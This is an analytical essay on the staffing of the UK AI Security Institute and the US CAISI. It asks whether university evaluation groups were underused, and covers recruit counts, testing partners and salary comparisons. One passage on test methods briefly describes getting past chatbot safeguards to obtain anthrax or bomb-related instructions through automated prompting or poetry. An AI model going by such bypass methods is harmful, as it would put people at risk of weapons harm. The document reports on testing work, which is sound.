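# Could University Machine Learning Groups Have Staffed Government AI Testing?

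## What government AI testing is and what has to be judged

In government AI testing, public bodies measure what advanced AI models can do and how easily someone could use them to cause harm. They do some of this work before a model's release, with access that the developer grants. Britain announced the first such body in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar ones in ten other countries.

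These safety institutes needed people who could design and run technical tests. In Britain and the United States, both critics and supporters noticed that many early recruits came from AI companies and from circles already worried about catastrophic risk. Universities had research groups with years of practice in measuring language models. Whether governments underused those groups depends on whom they hired, what the tests involve, and who counts as an academic.

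### The two institutes

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. That spring the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce. It put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge and by September had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute. Because the taskforce became the institute, a count of the institute's first recruits has to begin with the taskforce's staff.

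On 14 February 2025 the name changed again, to the AI Security Institute. In *Our 2025 year in review*, written while he was the institute's director, Beaumont (2025) linked the new name to a more focused remit. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had roughly 100 employees in all. These figures do not quite agree, which affects any estimate of the share of staff who came from universities. The institute's own figure is better for that purpose because it at least specifies technical staff. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million in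 October, close to two years of the institute's current budget.

The leadership has changed too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back as chief technology officer at the end of September. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

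The British institute is well resourced, but it can test unreleased models only if companies let it, because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to compel access. In September 2026, they write, the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

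The American counterpart is much smaller and less settled. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

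The body took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, with a second S), in the autumn of 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports an executive order directing the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is probably the background to the change. All three names refer to the same body.

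NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The centre also tests models before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for this pre-release testing.

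The centre does this on a small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If, for illustration, a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the full $10 million would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing.

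A bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would write the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. Roll Call reports that he proposed and then withdrew two amendments, one to authorise $100 million and one to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

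The centre also has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on models.

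This contrast limits what the American case can prove. The British institute has had the money and time to choose among candidates, so its staff list is some evidence of whom it prefers to hire. CAISI could lack professors simply because it lacks staff.

### What the tests consist of

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the end of 2025. Ilott and Leung explain in *Our First Year* that the institute combines several methods because no single test gives a full view of a model's risks.

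The quickest method is the question set. Software puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers, which gives a rough measure of what the model knows. This is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and university groups have long made them. In 2020 a team led by a doctoral student at Berkeley published MMLU, which was a standard test for language models for years. Two years later Stanford's HELM project ran about thirty models through a common set of benchmarks. A government question set on dangerous chemistry needs chemists to write it, but the rest of the work is the same as for other benchmarks. The questions must be unambiguous, the scoring must be fair, and the answers must be kept out of the model's training data.

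Benchmarks for government AI testing do not always come from universities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale made to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

Agent tasks test what a model can do over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The New York Times reported on one of the British institute's tasks, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute has also built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, as Beaumont notes. University researchers had begun to make agent benchmarks by 2023. The best known is Princeton's SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software faults. Agent tasks overlap with academic work, but less than question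 sets do, and simulated network attacks are fairly different from what most language-processing groups did.

In expert red teaming, people act as attackers. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's staff try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot, which produced them after a custom algorithm sent it thousands of automated prompts. Such an exercise requires skill both in getting past a model's safeguards and in judging whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. Academics do the first in public. Researchers in Italy, mentioned in the same article, used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. The second takes a weapons or biology specialist, and a language-processing group is no more likely than an AI company's engineering team to have one.

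Studies with human participants test whether people do better at a harmful task with AI than without it. Ilott and Leung compare these "uplift" studies to randomised trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates standing in for would-be attackers. The institute has also run a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. In the United States, NIST is taking comments on CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift studies until 22 February 2027. Universities have run trials of this sort for decades, but mostly in medicine, psychology and economics, so an institute that wanted this skill would have done better to approach psychologists than researchers who build benchmarks.

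Government testing also takes place under different conditions from academic work. The British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. A university group can know how to build a good test but have no experience running one under those conditions.

### Two pools that overlap

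The debate usually contrasts two groups of potential recruits. The first is academic machine learning. Its most relevant part here is the university evaluation group, a research team that mainly measures what AI models can do. These groups include the language-processing groups that build benchmarks. The second is the safety community, made up of researchers whose earlier work or funding centred on severe risks from advanced AI, whether they worked in non-profits, companies or universities.

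A person can fit both descriptions, because "academic" refers to where someone works and "safety community" to what they work on or who pays for it. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped found modern neural-network research. He also chairs the international scientific review of AI safety for which the British institute provides the secretariat, and he sits on the institute's advisory board. Someone could cite him as evidence either that the institute drew on universities or that it drew on people already alarmed about AI.

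Bengio's case shows two more ways to miscount. He made his name by building models, so his presence is not evidence that the institute used the people who measure them. He is also an adviser rather than a core hire. A core hire is someone an institute employs to direct, design or run its technical tests. Advisers, grant holders and contractors may shape that work, but they do not fill those jobs.

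Official descriptions are too vague to show where government AI testers came from. The AI Security Institute says that its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but this gives no proportions. Many researchers have also worked or trained in more than one of these places. Someone with a doctorate in language processing and one year at OpenAI would count as an industry recruit if classified by last employer, but as a university one if classified by training.

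### Three claims to judge separately

The complaint that governments neglected universities bundles together three claims, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong.

**Academics were rarely core hires.** Staff lists from the first two years could support this if they showed few people moving straight from a university post into technical work, and fewer still from evaluation groups. Professors in the posts that direct research would count against it, and the British institute's research director, for one, came from Oxford. But a few professors could hold top posts while very few academics worked below them, so the two levels have to be counted separately. The share of hires from evaluation groups also has to be compared with those groups' share of the people able to do this work. If both shares are small, the low number of hires may not be an anomaly.

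**The four usual reasons explain the scarcity.** These are low pay, pressure to publish, limited access to computing power and models, and lack of experience with AI agents. To explain why academics in particular were scarce, a reason must have affected them more than the people who did join. Low government pay, for instance, should deter someone on an AI company's salary more than someone on a lecturer's. Good evidence would be academics citing one of these reasons for turning down an offer, a rise in academic recruits after an institute removed one of the obstacles, or job requirements that evaluation researchers could not meet. The explanation fails if many academics applied and the institutes rejected them for other reasons.

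**University partnerships could have done the work instead.** This claim could be true even if every academic had good reason to refuse a government job. Examples of government funding for such partnerships are easy to find. Under the Biden administration, for instance, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on AI testing and evaluation. But the claim needs evidence that an institute used a university team's finished test on a model in time for the result to matter. Partnerships that produced papers but no usable tests would count against it, as would repeated failures over secrecy or deadlines.

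Partnerships also take up the institute's staff time, because staff have to specify the work and check it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They also list research funder among the roles the institute should avoid. If they are right, a partnership has to save more expert time than it uses.

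## Counting the academics among the first recruits

The number of academics among the first recruits depends on when the count stops, which jobs it covers and who counts as an academic. The British taskforce and the institute that replaced it named seven people in research roles in their first eight months. The number of them who count as the kind of academic at issue here can be zero or six, depending on the rule used.

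### Choosing a date, a set of jobs and a rule

The count depends on the date because the group was tiny and changed quickly. In its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named three researchers, all from universities. Yarin Gal, an associate professor who runs a machine-learning group at Oxford, would be research director. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, would help plan the research programme. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused a PhD in April to join the department that housed the taskforce.

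Seven weeks later, in its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury from Humane Intelligence, which she co-founded. The university share fell to three in five. In February 2024 Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more research directors: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. By then Krueger was returning to academia and Chowdhury had stepped back. This left Gal, Summerfield, Irving and Leung as the research leaders, the first two from universities.

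Britain therefore appears to have relied on professors if the count stops in September 2023, but not if it starts in October. The fairest choice is to include everyone named up to 5 February 2024, whether or not they stayed, because the institute had begun testing unreleased models by then and these people could have shaped its first tests. Later appointments belong in a separate count. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, as a government adviser and technology founder, but his background is irrelevant to a count of the first recruits.

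The count also needs to separate advisers from staff. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, sat on the taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, so he is an adviser in the British count. He is a core hire in the American count because the US institute hired him the following April to design and run its tests. The British board also included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a practising doctor and Yoshua Bengio. Counting its members as staff would add a famous professor, but also several people who were never going to test a model.

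Four rules for counting someone as an academic are plausible. The easiest uses the person's last employer, which captures an actual move out of a university. But it ignores everything before that job, and it fits doctoral students badly, since a university may train them without employing them.

Counting only recruits who still have a chair or lectureship to return to would miss an academic who resigned to join the government, arguably the clearest case. It also leaves open how to treat part-time fellowships.

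Counting every recruit with a doctorate as an academic is not much use, because doctorates are so common among AI researchers. Leung wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance before she worked at OpenAI, and many senior people in company laboratories also have doctorates. In practice, this rule mostly separates researchers from administrators.

Counting by research field fits the complaint best, because the complaint concerns groups that measure language models, not professors in general. But this rule also takes the most judgement, because a group's name seldom shows how much of its time goes into evaluation.

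### The British count

The table applies all four rules to the seven. The only doctorate the progress reports mention is Leung's, but Irving, Chowdhury and the three professors also have doctorates.

| Person | Role | Last employer | University post kept | Doctorate | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford | Yes | Yes | Machine learning |
| David Krueger | Consultant, left by February 2024 | Cambridge | Yes | Yes | Deep learning and AI alignment |
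| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford | Yes | Yes | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the minister | None clear; doctoral student until April 2023 | No | Unfinished | Advanced AI models |
| Jade Leung | Safety protocols; later chief technology officer | OpenAI | No | Yes | AI governance |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director, stepped back by February 2024 | Humane Intelligence | Harvard fellowship only | Yes | Social harms of AI |
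| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Google DeepMind | No | Yes | AI alignment |
| **Academics under each rule** | | **3, or 4 with Rajkumar** | **3, or 4 with Chowdhury** | **6** | **0 from a university evaluation group** |

A strict count of core hires would exclude Krueger, whose position BusinessCloud described as consultative, and Rajkumar, who advised the technology secretary, although he also helped Hogarth recruit. That leaves five people, including two professors, both of them research directors.

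Of the four people who held or were given the title of research director in this period, two were Oxford academics who ran research groups. One of them, Gal, kept his Oxford post while doing the job. This counts against the claim that the British institute shut universities out.

None of the seven came from a university group that mainly builds benchmarks or other tests of language models. Chowdhury came closest in subject, having led a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, but she did that work outside a university. Summerfield's appointment makes sense because he took charge of research on how AI affects people and society, which relies on the kind of human studies that psychologists run.

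Seven people are too few to prove that evaluation researchers were neglected. Suppose these researchers made up a tenth of everyone suited to the jobs. Seven independent picks from that pool would include none of them about 48% of the time. If they made up three-tenths, this would happen about 8% of the time. The zero in the table is therefore informative only if evaluation groups were a large part of the pool, and nobody has published an estimate of their share.

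The taskforce did not name the staff who worked under these leaders. In September 2023 it listed only five organisations where some of them had gained experience. Two were companies, DeepMind and Microsoft, and two were non-profits that work on AI safety, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The fifth, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is part of the University of California, Berkeley, so someone who came from there counts as an academic by last employer and as a member of the safety community by field. The list doesn't show what share of the staff were academics, because the taskforce gave no headcount for any of the five, and "experience from" could mean an internship several jobs ago.

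Hogarth published one measure of the team, its combined years of experience in frontier AI, meaning work on the most advanced models. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 in January 2024. By February the institute had 23 technical researchers, so they averaged roughly seven years each, if both figures cover the same people. The three years in June were those of Rajkumar, then the department's only frontier AI researcher. He had come from a PhD, so some of his doctoral research probably counted. Hogarth never defined "frontier AI", so it is unclear whether a lecturer's decade of building tests for older language models would have counted too.

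Two remarks suggest that the government thought of its typical recruit as someone from a company, though neither rules out academics. BusinessCloud reported in September 2023 that hundreds of people had applied and that technical recruits "from the AI sector" would join the professors. In February 2024 Hogarth praised the people who had chosen "to leave industry and join us".

### The American count

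The U.S. Department of Commerce named the U.S. AI Safety Institute's leaders in two rounds. In February 2024, it made Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). It named the other five in April (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

| Person | Role | Last employer | University post kept | Doctorate | Main field |
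|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House | None listed | No; law degree | Economic and technology policy |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST | None listed | None listed | AI measurement and standards |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center | None listed | Yes | AI alignment and model evaluation |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California | Unclear | Yes | Social science and human–AI teamwork |
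| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford | Yes, on leave | Yes | Political science and ethics |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House | None listed | Yes | Social effects of technology |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department | None listed | No; law degree | Administration |
| **Academics under each rule** | | **2** | **1, or 2 with Russell** | **4** | **0 from a university evaluation group** |

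The American share of academics, two in seven, is lower than the British share, and the roles differ even more. Reich advised the institute and dealt with civil society groups, while Russell worked on strategy and how to present it. Only Tabassi and Christiano had the job of running technical programmes or tests, and neither came from a university. Unlike in Britain, no professor on the first American leadership team directed research.

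The argument about academics and the safety community leaves out NIST's own scientists, such as Tabassi. She was a senior research scientist there and had led work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST has specialised in measurement for more than a century, so by choosing her the Commerce Department got measurement experience without recruiting from either group.

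Only Christiano's appointment caused a public row, and it set him against this in-house tradition. Before the department announced his job, VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. According to VentureBeat, staff feared that his association with effective altruism, a movement with an influential wing concerned about AI catastrophe, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed the hiring.

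Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists answered that President Biden's executive order had given the institute specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for them. Kaushik still sympathised with the worried scientists, because testing for hypothetical risks was new to an agency known for careful measurement. After the announcement, Ars Technica found no public sign that any NIST employee planned to leave. Axios published endorsements of Christiano from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and from the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

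The row over Christiano's appointment is poor evidence about universities, because nobody quoted in it proposed an academic instead. Christiano also had unusually direct experience, having launched one of the first projects to test advanced models independently of the companies that made them. A university evaluation group might have had people with better training in measurement, but in early 2024 few of them would have had that experience.

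### The first partners

An institute that hired no evaluation groups could still have paid them to build its tests. The British taskforce did bring in outsiders from the start. Its first report named six partner organisations:

- ARC Evals, the testing project that Christiano had launched
- Redwood Research
- RAND, a non-profit research institute
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm
- the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can steer technology
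- the Center for AI Safety

IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that three more organisations, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, joined in October. The second progress report added Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing data and models safely.

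None of the eleven partners is a university group. This is the strongest evidence of neglect in the early British record because the list is complete, not just a handful of senior appointments. A partnership also avoids some of the usual obstacles to hiring academics, since nobody has to resign from a university or live on a civil service salary. The taskforce did work with the University of Bristol, but on a supercomputer rather than tests.

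Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts, lists £406,100 for Trail of Bits to develop tests of models' cyber abilities between 18 September and 30 October 2023. It also lists a £487,325 contract with Faculty, running from 5 September to 3 November, which the government awarded directly, citing "a unique capability". Gryphon's work ran for twelve weeks from January 2024 and cost about £392,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

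That is almost £1.3 million for three short jobs. The Trail of Bits contract ended two days before the Bletchley summit, where the taskforce planned to demonstrate its first results. A firm can move staff onto a six-week job, but a university group would have had to use doctoral students who had theses to write and lecturers who were starting the autumn term. The deadline may therefore explain some of the universities' absence. It explains less by February 2024, when the institute said it had more than 20 partners. Hogarth named only three of the new ones, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, and none is a university either, though the rest could include some. Later that month the institute announced a collaboration with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, which is close to academia.

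University expertise also reached the taskforce through a partnership. The taskforce said it would work with Dan Hendrycks's team at the Center for AI Safety, the safety non-profit he ran. Hendrycks was one of the best-known benchmark builders to come out of academia, and had been the Berkeley doctoral student behind MMLU. Counting by organisation classes this partnership as one with the safety community and leaves out the university work behind it.

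### Who wrote the early papers

Author lists include some of the staff whom the progress reports do not name. The four papers below are a small, non-random sample. The taskforce cited two of them in October 2023 as recent work by its team and partners, and the other two are later benchmarks by institute staff.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" can also infer "B is A". Four of the seven authors listed a university as their affiliation, and one, Max Kaufmann, listed the UK AI Safety Institute. The paper first appeared in September 2023, before the institute existed, so someone must have updated his affiliation later. Using the paper's original date to work out when he was at the institute would therefore place him there too early.

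The other paper from the taskforce's list, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), describes a way of getting language models to produce good, varied writing. Its listed affiliations include a Cambridge laboratory, the University of British Columbia and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open language models. None is a government body, so the paper alone does not show which of its authors worked for the taskforce.

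*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out 110 malicious tasks. People wrote every task by hand and a second person checked each one, which is the kind of work a university evaluation group does. Six of the fourteen authors had a university affiliation. Five of the fourteen worked at the institute, and two of those, Gal and Xander Davies, were also at Oxford. The other nine listed a company, Gray Swan AI, as an affiliation. Three of them were also at Carnegie Mellon University, and one was at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. Alexandra Souly, who worked at the institute, had already led a paper on how to score attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

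By 2025 at least one academic from the earlier papers had moved into the institute's technical work. *The Reversal Curse* lists Asa Cooper Stickland at New York University, and Stickland is the second author, after Black, of *RepliBench*, the institute's benchmark on self-copying. The institute's page for that benchmark lists ten names but not their earlier employers.

*The Reversal Curse* and *AgentHarm* together list six authors affiliated with the institute, two of whom were also affiliated with Oxford. The author lists do not show whether any of the six came from a language-processing group or a group that mainly builds benchmarks, because most authors give their employer and not the group they trained in.

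Affiliations can also omit the government altogether. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, September 2024) lists Summerfield only at Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, although the institute had announced him as a research director seven months earlier. The review also lists Kobi Hackenburg at the Oxford Internet Institute. He later appears among the contributors to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

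Hannah Rose Kirk, whose research at Oxford included building test sets for language models, also appears on the list from the end of 2025. She is the clearest example of the kind of recruit that critics say the institute overlooked. One name on a list that late doesn't show that such recruits were common or that they arrived early, but it does mean that the zero in the British table should not be taken to describe the whole staff.

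### What the public record cannot show

The progress reports were partly recruitment advertisements, and they name the people most likely to impress other researchers. They omit even some senior staff. The government biography *Nate Burnikell* describes a career civil servant who was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led the institute's research and testing teams, but none of the first three reports mentions him. In May 2024, when the technical team had more than 30 members, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) again named only the leaders. Any count based on these reports therefore leaves out most of the people who wrote and ran the tests.

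The institute also has not published who applied. Hundreds of people applied in the summer of 2023. An absence of evaluation researchers among the recruits could mean that they did not apply, that the taskforce rejected them or that they turned down offers. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the taskforce's hardest challenge and that it could not match company pay, but he did not say how many of those who refused were academics.

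Online profiles could fill some of the gaps, but they would over-represent people who list their jobs publicly, and staff who work on weapons or cyber attacks have good reasons not to. The institute could settle the matter without naming anyone by publishing, for each year since 2023, how many of the people who applied for, were offered and took technical jobs came directly from universities, and how many of those had mainly worked on evaluation.

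## Do pay and hiring rules explain it?

Low pay, the usual explanation for why so few academics took government testing jobs, fits Britain badly because the AI Security Institute now pays most researchers more than a university would. In the United States, it holds for full professors, many of whom would take a pay cut, but not for people finishing a doctorate. Hiring rules matter more in the United States than in Britain, mainly because a citizenship requirement excludes about two-thirds of new PhDs in AI.

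### What the British institute pays

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing advert for its red team, lists five salary levels. Each salary consists of a base salary and a "technical allowance". The institute pays an employer pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary and nothing on the allowance.

| Level | Salary | Base salary | Employer pension | Salary plus pension |
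|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 | £76,545–£86,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 | £98,719–£108,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 | £122,851–£132,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 | £146,613–£156,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

The split makes the pension less generous than it looks. At level 7, the allowance is almost half the total salary, so the institute's contribution is 14.9% of the total. At the bottom of level 3, the contribution is 17.8%. Employers in the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the main pension scheme for academics at Britain's older universities, contribute 14.5% of salary. Contributions are only a rough guide to what a pension pays, but by this measure the two schemes are nearly equal.

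A lecturer on £60,000, a round figure chosen for illustration, also gets £8,700 in pension contributions from the university, for a total of £68,700. At the bottom of level 5, the institute offers £105,000, made up of a £61,620 base and a £43,380 allowance. Pension contributions of £17,851 bring the total to £122,851. The lecturer would gain £45,000 a year in salary, or £54,151 (79%) with pension included. One level lower, on a salary of £85,000, the gain with pension included would still be £30,019 (44%).

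Some of that £54,000 a year could disappear, though few academics would lose all of it. A lecturer who moves to London will probably pay more for housing, although the institute lets some staff work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. Many academics also earn money from consulting, which a civil servant may have to give up.

The result is similar at other career stages. A new PhD who would otherwise earn £42,000 as a postdoctoral researcher would gain about £28,000, pension included, by joining at the bottom of level 3. A professor on £95,000 would gain about £38,000 at the bottom of level 6. These university salaries are also assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because a professor would have to earn more than about £145,000 for the institute's top offer to be a pay cut.

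These are the institute's current pay levels, and the taskforce that recruited in the summer of 2023 may have offered less. If it did, pay could explain more of the early scarcity than it would at current levels, but it could not explain scarcity now.

### What the American centre pays

In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research scientist job at CAISI, as the US centre was then called, for $120,579–$195,200 a year. By February 2026, the range had risen to $121,785–$197,200, according to NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026).

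Professors' salaries are harder to compare with this because American universities usually quote them for nine months. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, which covers 134 departments and schools in 2025, gives medians of $131,032 for assistant professors, $149,014 for associate professors and $203,943 for full professors. Many professors pay themselves for part of the summer from research grants. Two extra months at the same rate would raise these medians to about $160,000, $182,000 and $249,000.

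The best pay figures for people finishing a doctorate come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency that surveys all new research PhDs. Its *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* reports that people who finished computing doctorates in 2024 expected a median of $180,000 in industry, $100,000 in an academic job and $70,000 as a postdoctoral researcher. The industry figure covers banks and chip makers as well as AI companies, so it probably understates what a leading AI company would pay.

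The evidence on company pay is less precise for more senior people. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000 and calls that "a fraction" of what industry offers even to median AI talent. This is a think tank's judgement, not a survey result, and the table lists it as a lower bound.

| Person | University | Government institute | Industry |
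|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | | | |
| New PhD | £42,000 (assumed) | From £65,000 | Higher |
| Mid-career lecturer | £60,000 (assumed) | From £105,000 | Higher |
| Professor | £95,000 (assumed) | From £125,000 | Higher |
| **United States** | | | |
| New PhD | $70,000 as a postdoc, $100,000 in other academic jobs | From $120,579 | $180,000 |
| Associate professor | $149,014, or about $182,000 with summer pay | Up to $195,200 | Above $250,000 |
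| Full professor | $203,943, or about $249,000 with summer pay | Up to $195,200 | Above $250,000 |

The American centre therefore offers a new PhD at least $20,000 more than an ordinary academic job and $50,000 more than a postdoctoral one. An associate professor might earn slightly more or less there. A full professor with summer pay would lose about $54,000 even at the top of the range. The loss would be larger for one leaving a private university, where the median nine-month salary in computer science is $230,000. These figures leave out pensions and other benefits.

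Congress has considered raising the pay ceiling. A draft bill would let the centre pay "critical technical experts" more than the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, allows, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The House science committee's narrower bill would cap the number of such experts, though Roll Call reported that its sponsor, Obernolte, acknowledged the right number was not yet clear.

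### Whether the pay gap explains who joined

AI companies pay much more than governments, and that attracts both academics and people from the safety community. Company pay can therefore explain why an institute ended up with recruits from the safety community only if those recruits accepted a larger pay cut than academics would, or if the institute did not approach academics.

Suppose an AI company would pay £200,000 to either one of its current employees or a university lecturer who earns £60,000. The institute offers both people £105,000. The company employee would take a pay cut of £95,000 a year, so they would accept only if the work was worth at least that much to them in other ways. The lecturer has already chosen a university job over the company salary, either by turning it down or by never seeking it, and would get a rise of £45,000 at the institute.

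If only money mattered, the lecturer should be easier to recruit. A lecturer who refuses must value something about the university at more than £45,000 a year, perhaps a permanent post, the students or the freedom to choose research topics. Any of these could be a good reason to stay, but low government pay doesn't explain the refusal.

The known moves fit this reasoning only loosely. Leung and Irving probably took large pay cuts when they left AI companies for the British institute, though their salaries are not public. In the United States, Christiano came from a non-profit, so he may have given up little pay. NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* lists $140,000 for new computing PhDs who went to non-profits in 2024 and $135,000 for those who went into government. Christiano was much more senior than a new graduate,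 so those medians only suggest that non-profits and government pay on a similar scale.

Professors directed research in Britain's leadership team but not in the American centre's, which fits the difference in pay. Britain pays more than most professors earn, while the American centre pays less than most full professors earn. But both teams are small and the American centre has much less money, so pay may not be the reason.

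There is little evidence on whether the institutes approached academics. The British taskforce clearly approached some, since its first three named researchers came from universities, but nothing public shows whether it contacted the groups that build benchmarks.

The taskforce's job adverts were at least open to university researchers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes an October 2023 advert for a senior research engineer, which called for excellent knowledge of several kinds of work on current AI systems, from training to deploying "and/or evaluating" them. A researcher who had spent years evaluating language models could have applied on that basis.

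### Competing on mission

The taskforce, chaired by Hogarth, addressed the pay problem in its second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The taskforce also conceded that AI companies offered prestige and a chance to learn, so a recruit would be giving up those as well as money.

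Economists would call this a discount, meaning the pay someone will give up to do work they value. Its size depends on what the person believes. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may work for half their salary to help measure that danger, while an equally skilled researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to take a cut for that purpose. An institute that recruits by appealing to its mission will therefore fill up with people who were already worried, even if its managers have no preference for them.

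This is the best case for pay as an explanation, because it accounts for the preference as well as the shortage. Some evidence supports it, since people did leave highly paid jobs to join, and hundreds applied. The taskforce also advertised for people who cared strongly about the social impact and long-term consequences of their work. A language-processing researcher might well care about both, but concern about the long-term effects of AI is especially common in the safety community, so the wording may have appealed more to its members.

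The argument is weaker for academics in Britain. A lecturer who would get a £45,000 rise by joining the institute wouldn't be taking a pay cut, so they wouldn't need to share its fears to accept the job. The mission could explain why company staff from the safety community joined when other company staff didn't, but it doesn't explain why benchmark builders on university salaries stayed away, unless they disliked the mission enough to turn down a rise.

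The AI Security Institute uses pay and working conditions, as well as its mission, to recruit staff. It sets salaries outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs, and at level 7 the technical allowance adds 94% to the base salary. It also advertises access to unreleased models, ample computing power and opportunities to publish.

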